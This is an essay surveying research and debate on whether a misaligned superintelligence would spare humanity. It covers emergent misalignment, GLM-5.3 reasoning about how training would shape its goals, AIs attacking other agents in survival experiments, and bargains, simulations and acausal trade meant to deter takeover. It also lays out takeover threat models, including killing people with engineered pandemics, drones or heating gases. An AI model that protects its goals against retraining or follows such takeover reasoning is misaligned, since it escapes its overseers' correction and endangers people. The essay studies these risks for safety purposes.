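In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four other models. By strengthening single features linked to traits such as deception and manipulation, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal. They then looked for human-written documents that might be the source of those features. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably make a model hostile, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Training a model on text about villains therefore seems much less dangerous than training it to reply as a villain would.

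In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that a hidden evil persona explains emergent misalignment. They measured how close each test question was to the centre of the harmful training examples in the original model's representations, and found that the fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another.

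If every model already contains a villainous persona, a small mistake in training a superintelligence could turn its whole character against people. If Li and colleagues are right, the hostility would mostly be confined to situations resembling the bad examples, and an AI might be vicious about some subjects and decent about the rest. Both accounts may be partly true, since they rest on different models and measurements.

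Either way, regard that comes from human writing seems easy to overwrite. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training included different kinds of text about AI. The text affected how well the models behaved at first, but after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four became misaligned, including the one trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs. This counts against Nesov's hope that a faint concern for humanity will survive from a model's early training. It doesn't refute him, because developers don't usually train their models on dangerous advice, and a model that gives misaligned answers may still have some concern for human survival.

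### Why caring in the wrong way could be worse

An indifferent AI would have no interest in making people suffer, but a hostile one might keep them alive to hurt them, which would take no more resources than keeping them alive to protect them.

A misaligned superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Mink, the imaginary chatbot that cages its users, has a strong interest in people and no ill will towards them. Covert sycophancy is a mild trait in a chatbot, but a ruling AI with the same trait might lie to everyone for ever to keep them content. Evidence that models are not indifferent to people therefore makes extinction less likely, but it raises the chance of a good outcome by less, because a good outcome also depends on what the AI wants for people.

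Emergent misalignment provides little evidence that an AI would pursue cruelty as a stable goal. The misaligned models produced hostile remarks and bad advice in a fraction of their answers, and researchers could reverse the change by adjusting a few internal features. However, people might be unable to reverse this kind of hostility in a superintelligence they could no longer retrain.

### Whether such regard would last

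A model's present values are evidence about a superintelligence only if something like them survives further training. There is new evidence that models sometimes consider the effects of training themselves. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reasoned unprompted about its own training. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading through routine tests of the model for the safety group Apollo Research. For example, the model considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely in later models, and it took that into account in deciding what to do.

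In the examples Højmark and Newman give, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce and at other times considered that possibility and went ahead anyway.

This fits MIRI and Nesov's shared expectation that a capable AI would protect its goals, including any slight regard for humans. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. But goal protection would preserve indifference or hostility equally well, as Højmark and Newman point out about misaligned goals in general. GLM-5.3 was also protecting what it took to be its developers' wishes, which is different from concern for people. It is unclear how much that loyalty would benefit anyone else if the model had escaped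 its developers.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which models learned to reason elaborately about how to earn reward. If so, a model may protect whatever it predicts its trainers will approve of, and may stop doing so when no trainers are left.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. That would make today's experiments a better guide to how those later models will behave. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Reflection could also change a model's values, as Soares argues, and no experiment has followed a model through years of independent thinking. Nor has anyone seen which values a model would choose for a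 successor if humans had no say.

### How far these tests can be trusted

Another weakness of the staged scenarios is that small changes in presentation can alter the results. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), AI agents in a simulated world ran short of the energy they needed to survive. GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Five other models never attacked. The victims were other AIs, so the experiment did not directly test regard for humans.

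Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until models behaved badly, so their results show what models can do, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model treats a staged death as fiction, cancelling the alert shows how it would continue a story rather than how it would treat a real person, and refusing to cancel it may show only that the model can tell which response evaluators prefer.

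People's safety from AI so far is poor evidence that the models have regard for humans, since a model too weak to take over would leave humanity alive whatever its goals. More than a billion people use AI outside the laboratory and no model has tried to exterminate anyone, but today's models could not do so if they tried. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, and they judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on that report,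 so it is weak evidence that the models are misaligned.

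## Whether trade, deals or outside powers would give an AI reason to spare humans

A superintelligence that placed no value on human lives might still spare people if it got something in return. The obvious thing for people to offer is their work.

### Comparative advantage

In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Each should specialise in goods where it has a *comparative advantage*, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make them than its partner would. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is far better at both, but a video takes it as much energy as four hamburgers, while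 a video takes the person only as much as one. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

The AI saves 10 joules by trading. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Trading benefits the AI more than leaving the person alone, but much less than robbing them.

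Working for nothing wouldn't save people either. Suppose the 100 watts a human body runs on would produce 1 unit of value if a person used it and 50 if a machine did. An AI that kept the person as a slave would gain 1 unit and give up 50. It would keep people for their work only if they used energy and land better than anything it could build to replace them, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did.

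He compares people to horses, which their owners sent to glue factories after cars arrived because a horse's work was not always worth the cost of its hay. His other example is the European conquest of America, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than the labour of the people living on it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) corrects the first example. Ricardo's theory compares trade with self-sufficiency, so it applies only to parties who own themselves and can refuse to trade. Horses never had that choice, and a conqueror need not offer it. The theory does imply that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they could have grown richer still by taking the land.

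Optimists reply that very unequal species often live side by side. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away. People and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but a swimmer usually goes elsewhere. Optimists argue that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to kill them.

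Ability alone doesn't settle which of these an AI would choose. But bees survive because people have no cheaper way to pollinate crops, and jellyfish survive because people rarely need the water they live in. A superintelligence could probably replace anything people do for it, and an expanding one would have a use for the whole Earth. A closer comparison is with the rainforest species that people have harmed without giving them any thought.

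### Wages when nobody steals

Even if AIs obeyed the law and left people's property alone, comparative advantage would ensure only that people could find useful work, not that the work would pay enough to cover their food. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) puts the chance that human wages fall that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting labor shortage pushes wages back up. If AIs can do every job, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which could be much lower. Food might also become more expensive, because AIs could outbid people for land, as Kulveit and colleagues also warn.

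Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, expects average wages to end up higher than before. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he calculates that a worker would earn at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. His model is more optimistic partly because it assumes that computing power grows without limit and does not include a fixed supply of land that would make food more expensive.

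Even so, workers' share of total income would fall towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At the higher brain estimate, 8 billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

Epoch AI points out that low wages need not mean starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. But their survival would then depend on AIs continuing to respect claims that people could no longer enforce.

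### Rights and bargains

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and human-level AIs with different goals are likely to face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Salib and Goldstein want the law to give both sides a stake in peace before any AI is dominant.

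Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. In an earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they wrote that merely giving AIs a right not to suffer needless harm, as some animals have, would do little. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, explains that peace based only on promises could collapse after a slight shift in the balance of power. But with contracts, people and AIs could make many small trades, and each side would lose the profit from future trades if it attacked.

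Trade gives an AI a reason not to attack only if it expects to gain more from trading than from attacking. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year from trade and expects this to continue for 100 years, so that peace is worth 100 units. A successful attack would be worth 500 units and a failed one nothing. If the AI has a 10% chance of winning, an attack is worth 50 units on average, so it keeps trading. If its chance rises to 90%, an attack is worth 450 units on average, so it does better by attacking, even though it still has all its legal rights.

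Some experts worry that such rights would also make it illegal to shut an AI down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance one right against another, so a state could still shut down a dangerous AI if it followed due process. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and of the computing power they need to exist, which seems harder to combine with an off-switch. It argues that even a superintelligence would have reason to keep to this arrangement, because AIs would want protection from one another as well as from humans.

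An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might hesitate to set a precedent of robbing the weak, but AIs could agree to protect only AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page from their book's online companion, that two superintelligences could jointly build a third that both trusted and gradually hand it the power to carry out their agreement.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes a more modest bargain, in which developers satisfy an AI's easily met desires for as long as they don't catch it undermining them. Training may leave an AI with a desire its developers never intended, such as for a high score on every task. If they don't satisfy it, the AI has a reason to cheat or seize control.

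For example, developers could choose a reward that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of the best available reward that takes few resources to provide. If the AI had no other unintended wants, it would rebel only if its chance of success was greater than 0.99 times the chance that the developers would keep providing the chosen reward. An AI that was 90% sure of being rewarded would need a chance of success above about 89%.

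Satisfying an AI's cheap wants would not restrain it if it also had larger ambitions. If nine tenths of its motivation was to get high scores and one tenth was to gain power, satisfying the first would leave it free to concentrate on the second. It is also difficult to find out what an AI wants. Redwood Research's proposal describes an informal test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a $50 donation to charity and a gamble on whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose the donation. Redwood Research offers the method for early AIs and warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still pose a high risk of taking control.

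### Keeping a promise after winning

A deal made while people can still switch an AI off protects them later only if the AI keeps the deal once they can't. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory negotiating with a young AI that could grow into a superintelligence. A reckless competitor is two months from building a different superintelligence, which would destroy both humanity and the young AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain if the laboratory let the AI grow and the AI gave humanity a good future in return. But people can't tell an AI that would honour the bargain from one that is lying, or one that is mistaken about what it will want when it is more intelligent.

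Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to you if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying it makes sense only if you are more than 80% sure it works. If the sellers can see that you know nothing about cars, they will offer you broken ones.

Agents that can inspect each other's reasoning can avoid this problem. In 2014 MIRI published work on FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. MIRI proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate. A program written to betray FairBot would gain nothing, because FairBot would not cooperate with it. People can't read a neural network this way, let alone predict what it will become. So a superintelligence could later conclude that people would have released it whether or not it meant to keep its word.

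An AI might keep its word because it valued doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this for much the same reason that they doubt an AI would be kind. They regard human honour as a shortcut that evolution happened to find, since a general dislike of cheating was easier to produce than an instinct to be honest only when it pays. Even among humans, honour often fails when one side is much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that some Europeans mostly kept their deals and that some of those tribes still exist.

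Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest against a deal in which people demand a large share of the universe. People who asked only to survive would need less than a billionth of it, so even an AI that cared only weakly about keeping promises could spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI's version of promise-keeping might be as far from the human one as eating ice cream is from having children. This hope depends on what the AI values, as does the hope that it will care slightly about people.

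Trade, legal rights and the Redwood proposal need a balance of power, because they work only while the AI gets more by cooperating than it could safely take. Once nobody on Earth can resist it, a purely self-interested AI would spare people only if it expected a reward or punishment from somebody it couldn't overpower. The arguments from aliens, acausal trade and simulations rely on such outsiders, so they could still apply then.

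### Aliens who might pay

As it spread through space, an AI might eventually meet an alien civilisation strong enough to bargain with. Greenblatt suggests that aliens who cared about humans might compensate the AI for keeping them alive. If the AI foresaw this, it could spare humans in the hope of being compensated later. Suppose it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving compensation equal to a millionth of its resources. The expected value would be a billionth of its resources, more than 60 times what it would lose by delaying its expansion for a month.

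For aliens to give an AI reason to spare humans, they would have to care about humans in particular. One of Greenblatt's readers put the chance that aliens would provide such a reason at 5 to 10%. The reader thought kind aliens might decide that a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for the loss of humanity. Someone might also pay an AI to harm people, perhaps to threaten those who cared about them, but Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

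The AI might also sell humanity without keeping anyone alive. Soares thinks it could scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the scans and revive the people. If the aliens would pay as much for scans as for living people, the prospect of payment would give the AI no reason to keep anyone alive.

### Trade without contact

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents that never meet or communicate but can predict each other. For example, there might be two worlds with no contact between them, one where people have solved alignment and one where an AI that wants only paperclips has taken over. The people in the first world could work out what kinds of AI might have taken over elsewhere and how those AIs would reason. They could then decide to make some paperclips if, and only if, they predict that the AI would spare the humans in its own world.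 If the AI predicts this decision and cares about paperclips everywhere, including those it will never see, it can get more of them by letting its humans live.

The first world could be another branch of our own. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Humanity may have solved alignment in some of those branches.

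Soares has argued that decision theory won't make an AI generous. An AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips, and it gains nothing by being nice to people whose behaviour doesn't depend on its own. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) quotes several of Soares's more specific objections to trade between branches.

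One objection is that successful branches may be extremely rare. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of solving alignment need not think that 20% of branches succeed. They may just be unsure how hard the problem is, and if it is too hard for us, we probably fail in nearly all branches. Soares supposes, for illustration, that success would require 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The successful branches would then have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. If the reachable universe contains 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, everything the survivors owned would be worth about a hundredth of a star to the AI.

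Soares also doubts that survivors could tell which AI to reward, since one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. He thinks the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves.

### An AI that might be in a test

Matolcsi's proposal gets round the problem of guessing what an AI wants, because the survivors would create copies of the situation and watch what the AI did. It works as follows:

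1. A civilisation that has solved alignment simulates many worlds that are about to build powerful AI.
2. In some of them, a misaligned AI takes over. It is intelligent enough to do that but not yet to tell that its world is a simulation.
3. If it leaves people free on Earth and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. It must do this before it becomes able to check whether its world is real.
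4. If it harms people or tries to check first, the simulators stop it. The best it can then expect is a computer to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these tests, so it has a reason to behave as if it were.

Let *q* be the probability the AI gives to being in such a test. Suppose that sparing people would lose it one planet if its world is real and gain it ten if it isn't. It should spare them if

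10*q* > 1 − *q*

which means that *q* has to be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The successful civilisation could raise *q* by running more simulations, but it would also have to pay more AIs.

For an AI that simply wants as many resources as possible, the number of simulations cancels out. What matters is the total payment. Let *p* be the share of civilisations like ours that solve alignment, *f* the share of its resources that each of them spends on these rewards, and *c* the share an AI loses by sparing people. If the civilisations have about the same resources, sparing people is worthwhile when

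*pf* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Matolcsi thinks enough people care about this to raise one ten-millionth of a successful civilisation's resources. If sparing people delays the AI by a year and loses it one part in 5.5 billion, the condition holds as long as more than about one civilisation in 550 solves alignment. Matolcsi also allows for a loss of up to one part in a hundred million, in case aliens are claiming space from the other direction, and about one civilisation in eleven would then have to succeed. If the share of civilisations that succeed were as small as in Soares's example, even spending all their resources would not be enough.

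Matolcsi replies that besides the branches that split off from the present, an AI should consider civilisations that were like ours 200 years ago, as long as they became similar enough to think of the same plan. Those civilisations would have had many more chances to turn out differently. This is a good answer to the claim that our failure is already settled, but it helps less if alignment is so hard that almost every such civilisation fails.

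Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a civilisation like ours would have an especially good reason to simulate this moment in history. He admits that if the AI thought of many other possible simulators with different goals, it might ignore them all and do what it wanted.

Soares also thinks an AI would recognise the real world by its computing power, which is far greater than any simulation's. The rule against checking first is meant to deal with this, because an AI in a simulation would already have failed the test if it waited until it was intelligent enough to be sure.

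Another objection is that a rational AI would refuse to give in to threats, because giving in would invite more of them. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten an AI with torture, but his proposal offers a reward, and even an AI that refused could keep running. He also thinks an AI that cared only about its own survival would be easier to persuade than one that wanted endless paperclips, because the first would gain little from the Earth's resources and lose a lot if the simulators switched it off.

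Matolcsi says he would give up planets for this trade, and that a small minority of survivors could supply enough of them. Someone who wanted to maximize total happiness might refuse, because people could otherwise live on those planets. Soares has conceded in discussion that such a trade might work, though he doubts it.

Matolcsi's scale of rewards would protect humanity better than individual people. He would give an AI ten planets for leaving everyone alone and deduct some for each death, but would still give it two if it permanently left some humans alive and free. An AI could therefore kill most people during its takeover and still receive a reward for preventing extinction.

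The offer would not work on some AIs. An AI might want something so cruel that no decent civilisation would give it planets for that purpose. Or it might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it had never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI this impatient with abstract arguments would struggle to take over the world, but he admits that some very politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously.

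## Whether the takeover itself would kill everyone

An AI that would let people live once it ruled might still kill many of them during the takeover, because it expected to lose otherwise or because a rival AI was catching up. An AI that kills only to win can stop once people are no longer a threat, but one that wants people dead will kill them even if it could win without doing so. To cause extinction, either kind would have to reach submarine crews, remote islanders and people in well-stocked bunkers. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want people dead, so the dispute is mostly about how much killing a takeover would require and how much an AI could carry out.

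### Killing in order to win

In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict with them, especially for a weak AI. Such an AI might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats if they didn't. Or killing people might be its only way to make sure they were harmless. A much stronger AI could disable people's weapons and guard them afterwards, so killing them would hardly improve its chances of winning.

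Suppose that an AI must choose between killing everyone and killing nobody. Let *k* be its chance of gaining and keeping power if it kills, and *n* its chance if it doesn't. Let *s* again be the weight it gives to human survival. It kills if

*k* − *n* > *s*

A weak AI might have a 90% chance of winning if it kills everyone and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Killing everyone would add 30 percentage points to its chance, so it would do so even if it valued their survival one hundredth as much as winning. A strong AI might be able to keep the risk from living humans below one in a billion, as Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could. It would then spare people if it valued their survival one millionth as much as winning, which is a thousand times more than necessary.

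Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion in his notes for Redwood Research. If the AI cared very slightly about people, that could save them from its industrial expansion, but it probably wouldn't much reduce the deaths in a takeover that the AI might lose. To prevent many of those deaths, human survival would have to be one of the things the AI wanted most.

Killing people could also reduce an AI's chance of taking over. Greenblatt mentions that an AI may want to keep human allies for a transitional period, and few people would side with an AI that had just destroyed a city. A weak AI also needs people to run power stations.

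An AI that had won most of the world but still faced some opposition might improve its odds of keeping control by exterminating most of the people who could fight back. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt expects more deaths of this kind if there are many rogue AIs, since only one of them has to stand to gain from a pandemic. If 20 AIs each had an independent 5% chance of standing to gain, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. He points out that precautions could prevent some of these deaths even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run.

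### When AIs fight one another

Christiano considers wars between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a delay of a few days could decide such a war but would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals.

The effect of a pause depends on how fast the AIs' industry grows. If an AI's factories double in number every ten days, a two-day pause leaves it with about 13% fewer than a rival that kept going. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably take no more than about 30 days, and a pause that long would leave the AI with an eighth as many factories as its rival.

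Even an AI that cared a great deal about people might not pause the war. If its rival was indifferent to people, losing would leave them under the rival's control, so the AI could conclude that its best chance of saving anyone was to win first. In the meantime, it might take people's electricity and farmland for the war.

It also would not help much if some of the AIs disliked fast industrial growth. Greenblatt notes that if several AIs have power and only some want to expand quickly, the expansion still happens unless the others fight them or they all reach an agreement. Soares, however, expects any such war to be short.

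AIs fighting a war could not keep people alive without risking defeat, but neither side would have a reason to search for survivors on an island it didn't need. Those survivors would die only if the war made the whole planet uninhabitable or the winner later set out to kill them.

### Whether an AI could kill every last person

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied this problem in 2025 with an engineer and a mathematician. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They suspected that humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war,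 engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every warhead. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND team found no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

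A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* was less reassuring in October 2026. It named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats that could end humanity this century, though it considered both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The commission's 35 experts compared 17 threats and put only these two in the top category, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026). They had in mind famine after a nuclear war and people using AI to develop biological weapons. The ranking shows that experts disagree about whether a nuclear war could leave no survivors, although these scenarios do not involve an AI takeover.

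The RAND team worried more about disease. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce humanity to 4,000, a pandemic would have to spare only one person in two million. The team thought an AI might be able to cause a pandemic that killed nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would then have to find them and kill them some other way. The team couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and did not rule it out.

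The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry could produce much stronger greenhouse gases, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team concluded that this was a true extinction threat and potentially refuted their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

They also considered combinations. An attacker who used several methods would not need any one of them to kill everyone, and survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Overall, they judged that AI would find it very hard to cause extinction but that it was not impossible. In every scenario, the AI would need to:

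- have extinction as an objective
- control the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

The last requirement is a serious obstacle for the weak AIs that have the strongest motive to kill. If most of the people who run the electricity grid died, the AI's own computers would probably shut down. An overwhelmingly strong AI could do without people but would have little need to kill them. The most dangerous AI during a takeover may therefore be one of intermediate strength, which has enough robots to replace human workers but is still too weak to ignore human armies.

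The requirement to hide applies mainly before a takeover. A ruling AI could build chemical plants in full view of people who couldn't stop it. It would also control the physical systems it needed, and it would probably have machines to maintain them. So RAND's list is a good guide to how hard extinction would be for an AI working in secret in a world that humans still run. After a takeover, the only requirement still unmet might be the objective of causing extinction.

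### The ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known story of an AI exterminating humanity is *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, describes the scenario's two endings. In one, the US government slows down and puts more resources into alignment. In the other, it keeps racing to stay ahead, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 eventually kills everyone. By 2030, Consensus-1 has covered so much land with factories and solar panels that people are in its way. It kills most of them with engineered diseases and the survivors with drones.

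Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, criticises this ending in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). Kaveh has always assumed that superintelligence is possible, but complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. In Kaveh's view, these scenarios assume that an AI could hack the physical world like a computer. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that an AI could not copy the world's supply chains overnight or prepare a synchronised attack on every continent without anyone noticing.

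Kaveh also rejects a common comparison with chess. You can be sure of losing to a much better chess player without knowing which moves will beat you. People who fear superintelligence often say the same about a conflict with one, so they see no need to explain how it would win. Kaveh replies that the physical world has friction and shortages that a chessboard lacks.

This objection is strong against an AI that starts with only intelligence. A chess champion with only a king would lose to a beginner with a full set of pieces, and an AI without factories or robots might be in a similar position. But in the scenario, Consensus-1 has both by the time it attacks. It builds them openly, with government approval, so it doesn't have to conceal most of its preparations or move everything at the last minute. Kaveh's argument about supply chains is therefore better evidence that 2030 is too early than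 that the killing would fail once the factories existed.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts the ending for a different reason. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario's technology would also help people defend themselves. If medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029, he finds it implausible that by mid-2030 nobody would have a wearable device that could make and inject treatments against new infections and poisons. He adds that advanced manufacturing would let people make many more things locally, without global supply chains. He concedes that his arguments about disease don't cover tiny killer drones.

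*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies that the AIs would be supplying these defences. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could refuse to invent a device that would spoil its plans, or supply one that didn't work. Buterin's defences would be much more useful if some strong AIs were still on people's side.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, that wouldn't explain how it would kill every human. He thinks those who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect imagining a war between people and machines. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt at an explanation, but finds its account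 of how this would happen unconvincing.

Marcus is right that a motive and great intelligence don't by themselves provide a method for killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes, argues that every route to human extinction requires events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. A takeover by superintelligence has never happened, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence about this risk than about the risk from asteroids.

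Showing that one extinction scenario is improbable also does little to show that extinction itself is improbable. In an earlier essay, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus called the scenario conceivable but very unlikely to happen as described, and warned that people tend to overrate the probability of vivid, detailed stories. Even MIRI, whose staff expect extinction, called it "unrealistically smooth" in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, since wars, scandals or new laws would probably slow things down. But if many other routes lead to extinction, each could be improbable without extinction being improbable overall. Critics can still reasonably ask for at least one route that works, and RAND's scenario of extreme heating comes closest.

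### Once the AI rules

*AI 2027* and the RAND study both focus on an AI that has to kill everyone before people can respond. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objects to this assumption in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could win in the same way, or it could hire and manipulate people until they hardly resisted. After that, it would have no deadline and could cause extinction by any method it chose, if that were its goal.

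The Rotterdam example also suggests that an AI would have less need to kill. If people surrender after one city is in ruins, an AI that only wants power has no reason to destroy another. The Observatory has a good answer to the claim that extinction is too difficult, but its condition "if it wanted to" leaves open whether an AI would want to cause extinction.

An indifferent AI could kill any survivors without intending to. The RAND team concluded that extinction was implausible in their three scenarios unless somebody intended it, but they were considering gases that an attacker would have to make in secret. Christiano stresses a different danger, an economy that heats the whole planet as a by-product. RAND argued that people could retreat to the poles, but that would not help if the AI's industry made the poles uninhabitable too, or covered them with factories.

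Slower changes could also cause extinction. Suppose a war and a pandemic left 800,000 survivors, scattered in small groups on poor land. If their numbers then fell by 2% a year, the last of them would die after about 670 years. That is beyond Greenblatt's 300-year limit, but humanity would still be extinct. People usually recover from disasters because they can move, trade and rebuild, and a ruling AI might not leave them the land to do so.

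But an AI in no hurry could also save people more easily. Building shelters during a war might make it lose, but afterwards they would take only a tiny part of its resources. An AI that cared slightly about humans could therefore kill billions during the war and then protect the survivors for as long as it ruled. The physical difficulty of killing everyone protects people mainly while they still have some control. After that, their survival would depend on whether the AI had any reason to spare them.

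### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly all of them. He puts the overall chance of a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity at 8%.

Greenblatt can imagine an AI that boils the oceans, shelters some people and lets billions die. Levin's first argument against this is that people who saw it coming would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a by-product while the rest survived, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care just enough about people to take power without bloodshed, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards.

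He also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths down, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once patients overwhelm the hospitals and the factories close. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the enemy defeats it. Hospitals, armies, electricity grids and supply chains protect people from AI in the same way. If they broke down while a disease was spreading or robots were multiplying, the remaining population would have little protection from the AI.

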